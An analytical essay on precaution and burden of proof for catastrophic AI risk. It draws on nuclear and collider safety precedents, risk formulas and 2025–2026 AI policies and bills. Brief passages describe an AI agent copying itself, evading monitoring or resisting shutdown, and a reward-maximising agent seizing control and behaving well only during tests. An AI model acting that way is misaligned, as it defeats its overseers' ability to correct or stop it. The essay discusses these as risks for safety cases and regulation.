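Human extinction is surely unacceptable, but the other conditions are harder to settle for AI. A patient who hopes that AI will find a cure, for example, cares a great deal about the gains. A consistent model is also not enough to meet the realism condition. Evidence that human disempowerment is a credible threat has to come from elsewhere, such as the behaviour of trained systems and how fast they improve. David Resnik, who defends a related principle, accepts a threat as plausible if scientific arguments support it, for instance because it fits what we already know or resembles something that has happened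 before. A threat can meet this standard and still be very improbable.

People who want to be cautious can still disagree about which option is cautious. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy takes an example from Hansson about a lake that seems to be dying. Adding iron acetate might save it, might be unnecessary, or might fail. The chemical would also do some harm to animals that drink the water. If the lake's death counts as −12 and the harm to animals as −5, the worst result of adding the chemical is −17 and the worst result of doing nothing is −12, so doing nothing is the maximin choice.

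A rival rule, minimax regret, compares each result with the best one another choice would have achieved in the same circumstances. Adding the chemical for no benefit gives a regret of 5, while doing nothing when the chemical would have worked gives a regret of 7. Adding it is therefore the right choice under this rule. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) rejects Gardiner's idea of a core principle and argues that a few practices from navigation match our intuitions about precaution better than any single rule does.

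### Which mere possibilities deserve weight?

Hansson examines mere possibility arguments. In the negative form, someone argues that A should not happen because it can lead to B, and B should not happen. In the positive form, someone recommends A because it can lead to something good.

High stakes sometimes justify acting on a danger that has not been ruled out. Suppose a visitor to an arms factory picks up a newly finished pistol, puts it to his head and is about to pull the trigger for fun. Someone warns him that it could be loaded. He should obviously listen, even though there is no reason to think it is loaded, because he gives up nothing by putting it down. Now suppose someone wants to stop research on tiny devices that carry drugs to diseased organs, because the devices might turn out to be poisonous after years of use. Hansson finds this argument much less persuasive, because the devices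 might also cure diseases better than existing treatments do.

Hansson proposes two tests for telling such cases apart. The first, the test of alternative effects, is whether A could just as plausibly lead to something good that matters at least as much as B. For example, insect-sized flying robots could carry out attacks, but they could also gather intelligence that makes war less likely. The second, the test of alternative causes, is whether B, or something as bad, is just as plausible without A. For example, critics had warned that nanotechnology would widen the gap between rich and poor. Hansson replies that almost any useful new technology could do this, so the risk is not a special reason to avoid nanotechnology.

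The danger that AI disempowers people does fairly well on the second test if the choice is whether humanity builds very powerful AI at all, because such AI can't take over if it is never built. It does worse if a single company is deciding whether to stop, because the company can say that a competitor would build the same system anyway. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, lists this thought among the likely reasons AI companies continue, and compares acting on it to always defecting in a prisoner's dilemma. Each company's excuse depends on what the others do, so it isn't a reason to reject an agreement that binds them all.

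The test of alternative effects is harder to pass, because powerful AI might also prevent disasters. According to Häggström, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson is willing to accept some risk from AI partly because it might save us from other threats. Whether this benefit balances the danger depends on how plausible each is, and we can't judge that from knowing only that both are possible.

Hansson later built the tests into a five-step procedure in *Coping with the unpredictable effects of future technologies* (2011). The first step is to search for possibilities that point in different directions. The second is a scientific check, which may refute some of them or make them more specific. The third is to apply the two tests. In the fourth, the surviving arguments count as more serious if the danger is new, has no clear limits in space or time, or would disturb a complex system. In the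 fifth, the decision-maker looks for a course of action that people could still defend afterwards, however things turned out. An AI takeover would be new and potentially unlimited, so it would count as very serious if it survived the scientific check.

Speculation also takes attention away from other problems. *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic* argues that far-fetched scenarios have crowded out questions that matter to patients, and recommends answering such scenarios with science and an analysis of the arguments. Physicists have twice had to respond in roughly this way to a fear that their work would destroy the world.

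### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In 1942, when about eight physicists met in Berkeley to discuss the atomic bomb, Edward Teller asked whether its heat could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing enough energy to spread the reaction around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer was alarmed enough to travel to see his superior, Arthur Compton. Hans Bethe, who later headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, calculated that the reaction was incredibly unlikely. Teller later had Emil Konopinski study the problem in more detail. Bethe told the story in a 1991 interview that appears in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

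Konopinski, Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report. A fusion reaction can spread only if each newly heated region of air produces energy faster than it loses it. Hot electrons radiate energy away, and air is so transparent that most of this radiation escapes. The physicists compared the gains with the losses at different temperatures, and deliberately overestimated the danger wherever they were uncertain. For example, they assumed that nitrogen nuclei would react whenever they collided with enough energy, and that every reaction would release as much energy as the most worrying one.

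The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, but above 100 billion degrees they were only about 1.6 times the gains. That margin would be thin if it were the only safeguard, but to start the reaction, a bomb would also have had to heat a ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to such a temperature, which was far beyond any bomb then under consideration. At very large scales, another process would also drain energy from the electrons.

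Bethe (1946) gave the public a simpler argument in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The air or water around an atomic bomb reached about 1 million degrees, compared with about 20 million at the centre of an ordinary star. Even at the star's temperature, fusion would take billions of years to use up its hydrogen. Physicists had tested the relevant theory in the laboratory, often at higher energies, so applying it to a bomb didn't mean extrapolating to unknown conditions. Stars provided a further check, since the elements in air and water are also common there and don't explode. Bethe still thought that any improved bomb would need its own detailed review before a test.

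A legend about the odds developed later. In a 1959 magazine article, the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly less. With about 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million chance meant roughly 7,000 expected deaths. Horgan gives Buck's figure as one in three million, which is a ninth as large. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the original wording and Bethe's reply that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." Bethe said in the interview that Compton had never seen the calculations.

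The 1946 Los Alamos report's conclusion is less confident than Bethe's. It calls further work highly desirable because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. Häggström compares this with OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which found that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources, and also called for more research. Häggström describes the Los Alamos report as if it came before the first nuclear test in July 1945, but it is dated a year later. By Bethe's account, the physicists had settled the question before the test, which weakens the parallel with a company that releases a system despite unresolved doubts.

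### Could a collider destroy the Earth?

The people building the bomb at Los Alamos raised and answered the question themselves, in secret, but colliders, which smash particles together at high energy, provoked a public argument. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a law article about attempts to stop colliders in court, describes the worry in 1999 that the new Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) at Brookhaven National Laboratory might create black holes. The physicist Frank Wilczek replied that this was not credible. Another fear concerned strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might turn everything they touched into more of the same.

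*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, by Jaffe, Busza, Wilczek and a fourth colleague, then set out what would have to be true for a strangelet to be dangerous. Strange matter would have to be stable in large amounts, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make such lumps, and their most stable form would have to be negatively charged. Experts considered each of these conditions unlikely.

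Similar collisions had also happened many times in nature. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, collide with each other and with objects such as the Moon. For one scenario, in which a collision makes empty space collapse into a different state, earlier researchers had estimated that about 10^47 comparable collisions had occurred in the part of the universe whose effects would have reached us. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10^11 collisions in its lifetime. Dividing RHIC's total by the natural total gives an upper limit of about 2 × 10^−36 on the chance of this disaster.

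A determined critic could get around the evidence against dangerous strangelets by supposing that strangelets form only when gold nuclei collide, only at RHIC's energies or above, and only at rest. The Moon's survival would then be no evidence that RHIC is safe. Jaffe and colleagues replied that no limit can be put on the danger if people may make arbitrarily poor physical assumptions. They also pointed out that avoiding the cosmic-ray evidence this way doesn't make a dangerous strangelet any more likely. They did not say what probability of disaster would be acceptable, or weigh the probability against the harm.

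The same fears returned with the much more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva. Its operator, CERN, had asked a panel of independent experts for a safety report, which appeared in 2003. CERN then commissioned an update, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008). Four of the five authors worked in CERN's theory division, so critics had some reason to want an outside check.

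The update calculated that more than 3 × 10^22 cosmic rays with at least the LHC's collision energy had struck the Earth since it formed. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10^17 collisions, so the Earth had already undergone the equivalent of the whole programme about 100,000 times. The Sun, with 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, had undergone it about a billion times.

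This argument had a gap, because a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving fast and might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC could be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues replied that black holes that small should decay almost at once. If they didn't, most would carry an electric charge, and those made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun long ago. If they were both stable and neutral, they would either grow too slowly to harm the Earth for billions of years or already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

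In both precedents, the people who wanted to go ahead carried the decision burden, and they met it by arguing that a specific mechanism would not cause a catastrophe. Theory could help because well-tested laws governed that mechanism and physicists could make pessimistic assumptions about whatever those laws left uncertain. They could also check their conclusions against observations of stars and cosmic rays. Nobody has comparable laws for how a trained network will behave when it is much more capable than today's, and there are no known cases of superintelligent machines to check predictions against.

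### What if the safety argument is wrong?

A safety report that puts the chance of disaster at one in a billion gives that chance only on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, include the chance that it isn't:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Here X is the disaster and A means that the argument is sound. Suppose the report gives a one-in-a-billion chance of disaster, but there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that its argument has a serious flaw. If it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. The first term of the sum is then about one in a billion and the second is one in a million. The overall chance is therefore about a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possible flaw.

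One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance that an argument is flawed. Ord and colleagues cite research suggesting that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all of them received as much scrutiny as those in the leading journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. The strangelet analysis behind the RHIC safety case took about 30 steps to limit the risk to two in a billion per year. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%.

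That analysis had a gap. Even if disasters had destroyed most planets like ours, all the survivors would be on planets that had escaped, so the Earth's survival alone is poor evidence that such disasters are rare. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed this in 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years. The conclusion still held after they corrected for it, and they put the risk from accelerators below one in a trillion per year.

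A worse error came in 1954, when American scientists expected the Castle Bravo nuclear test to yield 4 to 8 megatons and it yielded 15. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. The scientists understood the theory, but their model left out the contribution of one kind of lithium. An error of this size would easily exceed a safety margin of 1.6, so it mattered that the Los Alamos margin was that thin only at temperatures no bomb could produce.

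Ord and colleagues then ask what it would take for the LHC to be acceptable. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and a disaster would kill the 6.5 billion people then alive, the chance of disaster had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. If the chance of a serious flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They think it overly bold to assume such a low figure without further argument, and conclude that the existing safety report should not be treated as the final assessment.

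The weak point is the chance of disaster if the safety argument fails, since few people have any idea what it is. As in the reply to critics of RHIC, finding a mistake in a proof of safety leaves us with whatever reasons we already had for expecting a disaster. If those reasons were very weak, the chance of disaster may be far below 0.15%. Ord and colleagues accept that a second, independent argument can reduce the danger from flaws, and they praise the layered case that black holes pose no danger for this reason.

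The formula also applies to optimists about AI. The strong optimist considered by Cappelen and colleagues puts the chance of destruction at 0.01%. If there is a 10% chance that the optimist's reasoning is flawed, and a 5% chance of destruction if it is, the overall chance is about 0.5%, or 50 times the optimist's estimate. The same correction lowers the estimate of someone who is nearly certain of doom, because most mistakes in that person's argument would mean survival is more likely than they think.

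### Dangers on both sides

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, objects that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, because both acting and not acting carry possible dangers. A regulator who keeps a new drug off the market prevents its side effects, but patients may die without it. Similarly, building powerful AI could lead to disaster, and not building it could leave us without the means to stop a future pandemic. A principle that forbids any option whose dangers have not been ruled out would forbid both.

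Daniel Steel argues that a precaution must be proportional. It has to be consistent, so the version of the precautionary principle used to justify it must not also forbid it. It should also be efficient, so if several precautions are consistent, those with smaller drawbacks are better. If a country bans AI research because a takeover is merely possible, the same standard of evidence would forbid the ban, because the ban could possibly lead to a war. A standard that requires a plausible mechanism and some supporting evidence may forbid the research or the ban but not both.

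Steel's answer works, but it requires giving up the weakest knowledge condition, that a harm has not been ruled out. This condition is so easy to satisfy that harms from the precaution nearly always meet it too. Sunstein accepts a narrower principle against catastrophes whose probabilities nobody can estimate, so he and Steel disagree less than their views on the principle's name suggest.

There is also a mathematical objection to a very strict precautionary principle. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* (Stewart 2025) discusses Martin Peterson's case against a precise version of it. A precise rule can demand too much. For example, if we must always choose the option with the lower chance of catastrophe, we must give up every other benefit of a technology to reduce that chance from two in a trillion to one in a trillion.

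### Pascal's mugging

The expected-loss rule has a similar problem when the possible loss is vast enough. In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed mugger asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back something far more valuable the next day. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can always promise more. If Pascal gives him one chance in 10^15 of keeping his word, a promise of 10^18 coins is worth 1,000 coins on average, which is more than the wallet holds. A stranger can therefore take money from anyone who follows the rule strictly by making a large enough promise.

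Häggström shows that even a tiny probability can give a huge expected death toll if enough lives are counted. A one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people comes to 8,000 expected deaths. If the count includes everyone who might live on Earth in future, which Bostrom conservatively puts at 10^16 people, it comes to 10 billion. Larger estimates include people living throughout the galaxies or as computer programs, and with these even a chance of one in 10^30 can come to trillions of expected deaths. Häggström remarks that crossing a street is probably more likely than that to set off a global catastrophe, and that nobody could live by such calculations.

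One reply is that far-fetched dangers tend to cancel out. Ord and colleagues consider the objection that nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. They answer that holding on to the pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, since there is no plausible mechanism either way. Hansson's tests rest on much the same idea, which explains why a specific mechanism matters so much. This reply doesn't help when one danger has a mechanism and its opposite has none.

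Another reply is to ignore chances below some limit, such as one in a million, but small risks add up. If a million laboratories each ran an experiment with an independent one-in-two-million chance of destroying the world, each could ignore its own risk, yet the overall chance of destruction would be about 39%. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas have shown that we must accept one of three unpalatable consequences: giving up guaranteed benefits for tiny chances of enormous ones, turning down enormous benefits to avoid a tiny extra risk, or ranking our options inconsistently.

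People who worry about AI usually answer that their case doesn't depend on tiny probabilities. Häggström puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages, and Carlsmith's later estimate was more than 10%. At that level, the problem of the mugger doesn't arise, just as it doesn't for a driver who wears a seat belt. But a defender of the power-seeking models who claims only that catastrophe is possible can't give this answer, because, like the mugger, they describe a vast harm without giving a reason to think it likely.

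### A Compton calculation for AI

In 2025 Tegmark called on AI companies to calculate the chance of losing control of superintelligence before they build it, as Los Alamos had calculated whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere. He named this chance the "Compton constant" and calculated it to be about 90%. In a paper, he and three of his students measured how well weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones in several games, then extrapolated the results to larger differences in ability.

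The demand is fair, since a company that has to publish a figure must also publish its assumptions. But the comparison with Los Alamos makes the result look more reliable than it is. Konopinski and his colleagues could overstate the danger at every step and still find the reaction impossible, because they knew which quantities mattered. Nobody knows whether success at supervising a player in a game predicts success at supervising a machine that could run a country. A calculation that assumes it does is closer to a forecast than to a safety proof, and applying Ord's formula should lower a figure of 90%.

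The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan doubt that anyone can usefully estimate the probability that AI will cause human extinction. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) considers three sources for an estimate. Insurers can count past accidents, but AI has never caused human extinction. Physicists can derive a risk from theory, but no such theory exists for AI. That leaves personal judgement, and Kapoor and Narayanan see no evidence that anyone's judgement about such an event is reliable. In one forecasting tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among people with a strong record of forecasting other events, and months of discussion did little to narrow the gap.

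Häggström agrees that there are no reliable estimates, but draws the opposite conclusion. He imagines a taxi driver who offers to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. A company that releases a dangerous AI system would be risking far more lives, without having asked the people at risk. Häggström wants democratic consent, though not a veto for each person, since that would stop almost every large project. He also holds that developers must show convincingly that the risk is small before they deploy a system.

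Aaronson puts his "Faust parameter", the highest chance of extinction at which he would still let AI development continue, at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately. If every release carried an independent 2% chance of extinction, humanity would be more likely than not to be extinct after 35 releases.

Kapoor and Narayanan are right that a government shouldn't impose severe restrictions because of a number that nobody can justify. But a government that refuses to use a number still has to choose a policy, and carrying on as before makes sense only if the danger is small enough. Under the expected-loss rule, a test that did harm equivalent to 80 deaths and prevented the catastrophe would be worthwhile at any chance above one in 100 million, so the experts and the forecasters could both support it despite their disagreement. Even if the test removed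 only a thousandth of the danger, the threshold would be one in 100,000. The disagreement probably matters more for a worldwide ban lasting decades, because the harm from the ban could be enormous. People also disagree about whether a ban would work as much as they disagree about the danger itself.

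## Who has to show safety under current AI rules?

People who disagree about the chance of an AI catastrophe can still agree on who has to produce evidence about a new system. Rules differ in who must produce the evidence, what triggers the duty, what standard the evidence must meet, and what happens if it falls short. The last of these determines who has the burden of proof. Suppose tests neither find a dangerous ability nor rule one out. If the model has to stay off the market, its developer has the burden, even if government staff ran the tests. If the developer may release it anyway, whoever wants to stop the release has the burden.

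### The "cannot rule it out" trigger

Anthropic's 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy tied stronger safeguards to what its models could do. One threshold was whether a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training to make a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the safeguards the company switched on for Claude Opus 4 that May to make the model harder to misuse and its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, harder to steal. Anthropic had not found that Opus 4 passed the threshold but could no longer rule it out, as TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules* explains.

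Suppose a test score above 80 shows that a model is dangerous and a score below 50 shows that it isn't. A rule that waits for proof of danger triggers safeguards only above 80, whereas a "cannot rule it out" rule triggers them from 50 up, so developers must also apply safeguards when the result is inconclusive. Betz's falsificationists similarly keep every climate scenario under consideration until someone refutes it.

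Anthropic's decision is easier to defend than an argument from bare possibility, because there was some evidence of danger and the remedy was modest. The system card, a report published with the model, described a trial in which participants wrote plans to acquire a biological weapon. Those using Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those using only the internet. Customers could still use the model after the decision. The same trigger would be much harder to defend if it led to a ban, since a developer can rarely rule out every danger.

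Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. In the announcement, Anthropic (2026) still called it a voluntary framework and said the changes would make its decisions more transparent and accountable. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since July, has sections on industry-wide recommendations, a roadmap for safety work, and regular risk reports. Notes on the numbered safety levels behind the 2025 decision are now in an appendix.

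Anthropic still compares its models with thresholds. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, it treated the model as having reached a threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. In November, it judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed a higher threshold for help with new kinds. An expected speed-up is enough to meet a separate threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic said in a November securities filing that it had met this threshold because of what it expected from future models, not what it had observed in current ones.

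Anthropic still judges its own evidence. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI welcomes the risk reports but notes that they rely largely on self-reporting. It also prefers honesty about the company's constraints to promises the company wouldn't keep. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, sees flexibility as the new policy's basic principle and says the rewrite broke promises people had relied on. Since April, according to Anthropic's log of changes, the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has been able to request external reviews of the risk reports. But Anthropic can still rewrite its policy, so it can lower the standard when a model fails to meet it.

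### Making a safety case

A safety case requires more of a developer than passing a list of tests. Britain began to require safety cases for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha disaster killed 167 people in 1988. The operator has to explain why its platform is acceptably safe, and the regulator looks for gaps. The regulator can reject the case over one unsupported step, without having to show that the platform will explode.

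In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to AI. A developer could argue that its model can't cause a catastrophe, that safeguards would stop it if it tried, or that it can be trusted not to try. Suppose a company wants to run a coding agent on its own servers. It might claim that the agent can't copy itself elsewhere, citing tests in which the agent tried and failed. If the next version succeeds, the company needs a different argument. It might argue that its monitoring would catch an attempt in time, but it would then have to test the monitoring against an agent that tries to evade it.

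Possibility models have a modest use here, which is to suggest questions that a safety case should answer. The agent at the fork stays on because shutdown would keep it from reaching a better outcome, so a safety case for a coding agent should explain what stops it from resisting shutdown for the same reason. Reviewers can ask for this explanation without claiming that resistance is likely.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework requires a safety case before the company releases a model that has reached certain levels of dangerous capability. But as at Anthropic, the reviewers who decide whether the case is good enough answer to the company.

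### Laws already in force

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties for general-purpose models on providers whose models have "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model has this risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations. A provider may argue that its model is an exception, but must give "sufficiently substantiated arguments", so the provider carries the burden of proof at this stage. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, and report serious incidents.

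Companies that sign the EU's code of practice also agree to give regulators a report before release, explaining why they consider the risks acceptable. The report comes close to a safety case. The code lists loss of control among the risks to consider, along with cyberattacks and weapons. A company that doesn't sign must show by other adequate means that it complies with the Act.

The EU AI Act doesn't require approval before release. But since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict or withdraw them, and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can ask a provider to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it. The provider therefore has to produce evidence from the start, but inconclusive evidence doesn't keep its model off the market.

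California requires less. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Tam summarises in *United States*, took effect in January 2026 and requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents. The main duties apply to companies that train models with more than 10^26 operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each company writes its own framework and can be fined up to $1 million per violation for not following it. The law doesn't set a level of safety that a model must reach or give the state power to refuse its release. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

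### Proposals in Congress

The US federal government relies mainly on voluntary measures. In September 2026, company leaders signed an accord with President Trump that focuses largely on steps such as safety audits, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). An executive order of 2 June invites developers to give the government early access to their models but expressly does not authorise mandatory licensing.

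Even so, the government forced Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*. Five senators called this approach ad hoc and unpredictable, and asked for a process set out in law. Without a stated standard, a developer can't know what evidence would satisfy officials.

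By early December, members of Congress had proposed several ways of setting one. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three: Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two Democrats and a Republican. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* describes a fourth, the American AI Security Act, which would involve the National Security Agency. Anthropic has also circulated its own draft bill, which Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) summarise. None of these proposals is law.

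| Proposal | Who produces evidence | What starts the duty | Standard | If the model falls short |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations | A planned release | Federal approval | No release |
| FRONTIER Act | Developers, checked by independent organisations | Training with more than 10^26 operations (July text) | No binding federal safety standard | Government may block a dangerous model |
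| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies | Planned use inside or outside the company | Government safety standards | Commerce Secretary may block release |
| American AI Security Act | Developers give the NSA access and information | A planned release or major change | NSA recommendations | Generally no deployment |
| Anthropic's draft | Developers and registered outside evaluators | Being a very large developer | No imminent danger of a listed catastrophe | Commerce Department may ask a judge to suspend the model |

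Inconclusive tests would have different effects under these proposals. Under the MONITOR Act, a model without approval stays unreleased, so its developer carries the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's draft, the government can stop a model only if there is a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. The danger must also come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model that evades its developer's control. Being unable to rule out such a catastrophe would not give officials grounds to ask a judge to stop the model.

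The American AI Security Act would initially put the burden of proof on the developer, but that burden could shift to the government. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government didn't finish in time, the developer could deploy the model. A short deadline prevents officials from blocking a model through delay, but an understaffed agency could let through a model that nobody had properly examined.

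The revised FRONTIER Act would give the government stronger powers than the July version. According to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026), the July version would have required risk plans, incident reports and independent verification. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that it left developers to decide whether to release models that pose a serious threat. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the July version would also have overridden some state rules, while the revision would let more protective state laws survive. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised bill would also let the government block dangerous models.

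They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of their three, but criticise its timing. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately, while most other measures would start only after 18 months. Until then, the government would have to find a danger before it could act, and developers would not have to meet the Act's standards. Representative Celeste Maloy, the Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

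Representative Pramila Jayapal's charter proposal most plainly puts the burden of proof on developers. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that developers would have to demonstrate the safety of high-risk systems in isolated government testing facilities. The proposal is only a framework so far, and it would also change who sits on AI companies' boards and which other businesses those companies may own.

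### Why ask developers?

Before most of these rules existed, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues argued in an influential paper, *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (*Science*, 2024), that developers should show that their plans keep the risks acceptable, as makers of aircraft and medical devices do. They reasoned that tests easily miss problems and that governments might not build up enough expertise quickly, so nobody should treat powerful systems as "safe unless proven unsafe".

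A developer can change its model, run it millions of times and examine its training, while an outsider usually sees much less. It makes sense to ask for evidence from whoever can most easily produce it. This argument doesn't depend on the power-seeking theorems, and it would apply even to someone who thought the danger was small. It doesn't settle how much evidence to demand.

Another *Science* article that year, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* by Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, relied much more on theory. In their model, a sufficiently capable agent that plans over long periods to maximise a reward would have an incentive to take control of that reward and keep people from interfering. Testing might not help, because an agent that recognised a test could behave well until it was over. They therefore proposed that governments ban the building of sufficiently capable agents of this kind.

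The point about testing is sound if the agent can recognise tests. If safe and dangerous agents are equally likely to pass, Hahn and Oaksford's version of Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by one, so a pass doesn't change them. But a developer can't meet a burden of proof by testing if no test result counts, which is why Cohen and colleagues argue for a ban. The case for the ban depends on whether developers would build agents that fit the model. Turner objects that training with rewards doesn't necessarily produce a system that tries to get more reward. Cohen and colleagues limit the ban to a particular kind of agent, so this objection is stronger against applying their argument to every large language model than against the ban itself.

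The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, goes further. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that people can do so safely and controllably. Consensus is a demanding standard, because a determined minority of experts could keep the ban in place. Supporters can answer that the possible harm includes everyone's death. In Congress, Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI that is too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

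Common Dreams also describes proposals Amodei made on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to assess risks before training advanced models or using them internally. Independent testers would examine the models, evaluators inside companies would have "employee-like access", and the government could block models it found unsafe. A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still opposes a general pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

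The proposals would require more of developers than Anthropic's draft bill from a few weeks earlier. With a risk assessment before training, developers would have to produce evidence before the dangerous system exists, whereas the draft bill would let officials act only on an imminent danger. Amodei's waiting period is closest to the SAFE AI Act, which would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow.

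Voluntary promises are weak even when the companies making them are sincere. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, Schiff argues that a company that takes care may fall behind competitors that don't. If careful testing takes two months, a company that does it alone loses two months to every rival. A rule that binds all the companies removes much of that disadvantage, at least within the country that makes the rule.

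### Regulatory capture and resilience

Axios reported in December 2026 that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation to serve its own interests. Safety evidence is expensive to produce, and a rich company can afford it more easily than a new competitor can. Anthropic's earlier framework partly addresses this concern because it would exempt most start-ups. According to Baker Botts, it would cover a developer only if it makes very large models and either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research.

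Other parts of Anthropic's draft give Sacks's charge more support. The bill would override some state rules, and companies could pay their evaluators directly as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. An evaluator that wants to be hired again may still be lenient with its client. This is a good reason to change who chooses and pays evaluators, but not to free developers from the burden of proof.

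The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) finds that the most important requirements in a framework OpenAI proposed, including evaluations of severe risks and independent audits, rely on methods that don't yet exist. If a law required a passing result before anyone had written a reliable test, regulators would have to block every model or accept weak evidence. In the meantime, developers can report incidents and give evaluators access, since neither depends on a finished test.

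*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) argues for putting more effort into society's resilience to harm, which it calls the most neglected defence against AI risks. A hospital that repairs a flaw in its software is safer from attack whether the attacker uses an American model, a foreign one or none at all. A duty on American developers can't provide such broad protection. Resilience would help less against a system that had already permanently disempowered people, because nobody would be able to recover. Resilience and duties on developers can work together, and the paper also calls for institutional reform.

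### Should evidence come first?

In *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024), Bommasani and other researchers argued that scientific understanding of AI's risks should guide policy. A 2025 Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal applies a similar idea. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the bill would require developers of the largest models to take part in tests run by the Department of Energy, which would then use the results to recommend permanent rules. These recommendations would cover "evidence-based standards" and licensing requirements, according to the text on congress.wiki.

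*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns against demanding too much evidence before any regulation. The tobacco industry spent decades asking for more research while people died. AI companies hold much of the evidence about their own systems and influence what researchers study, and new kinds of harm leave no record until they happen. The paper therefore argues for early rules that produce evidence, such as duties to document models, report incidents and give outside auditors access.

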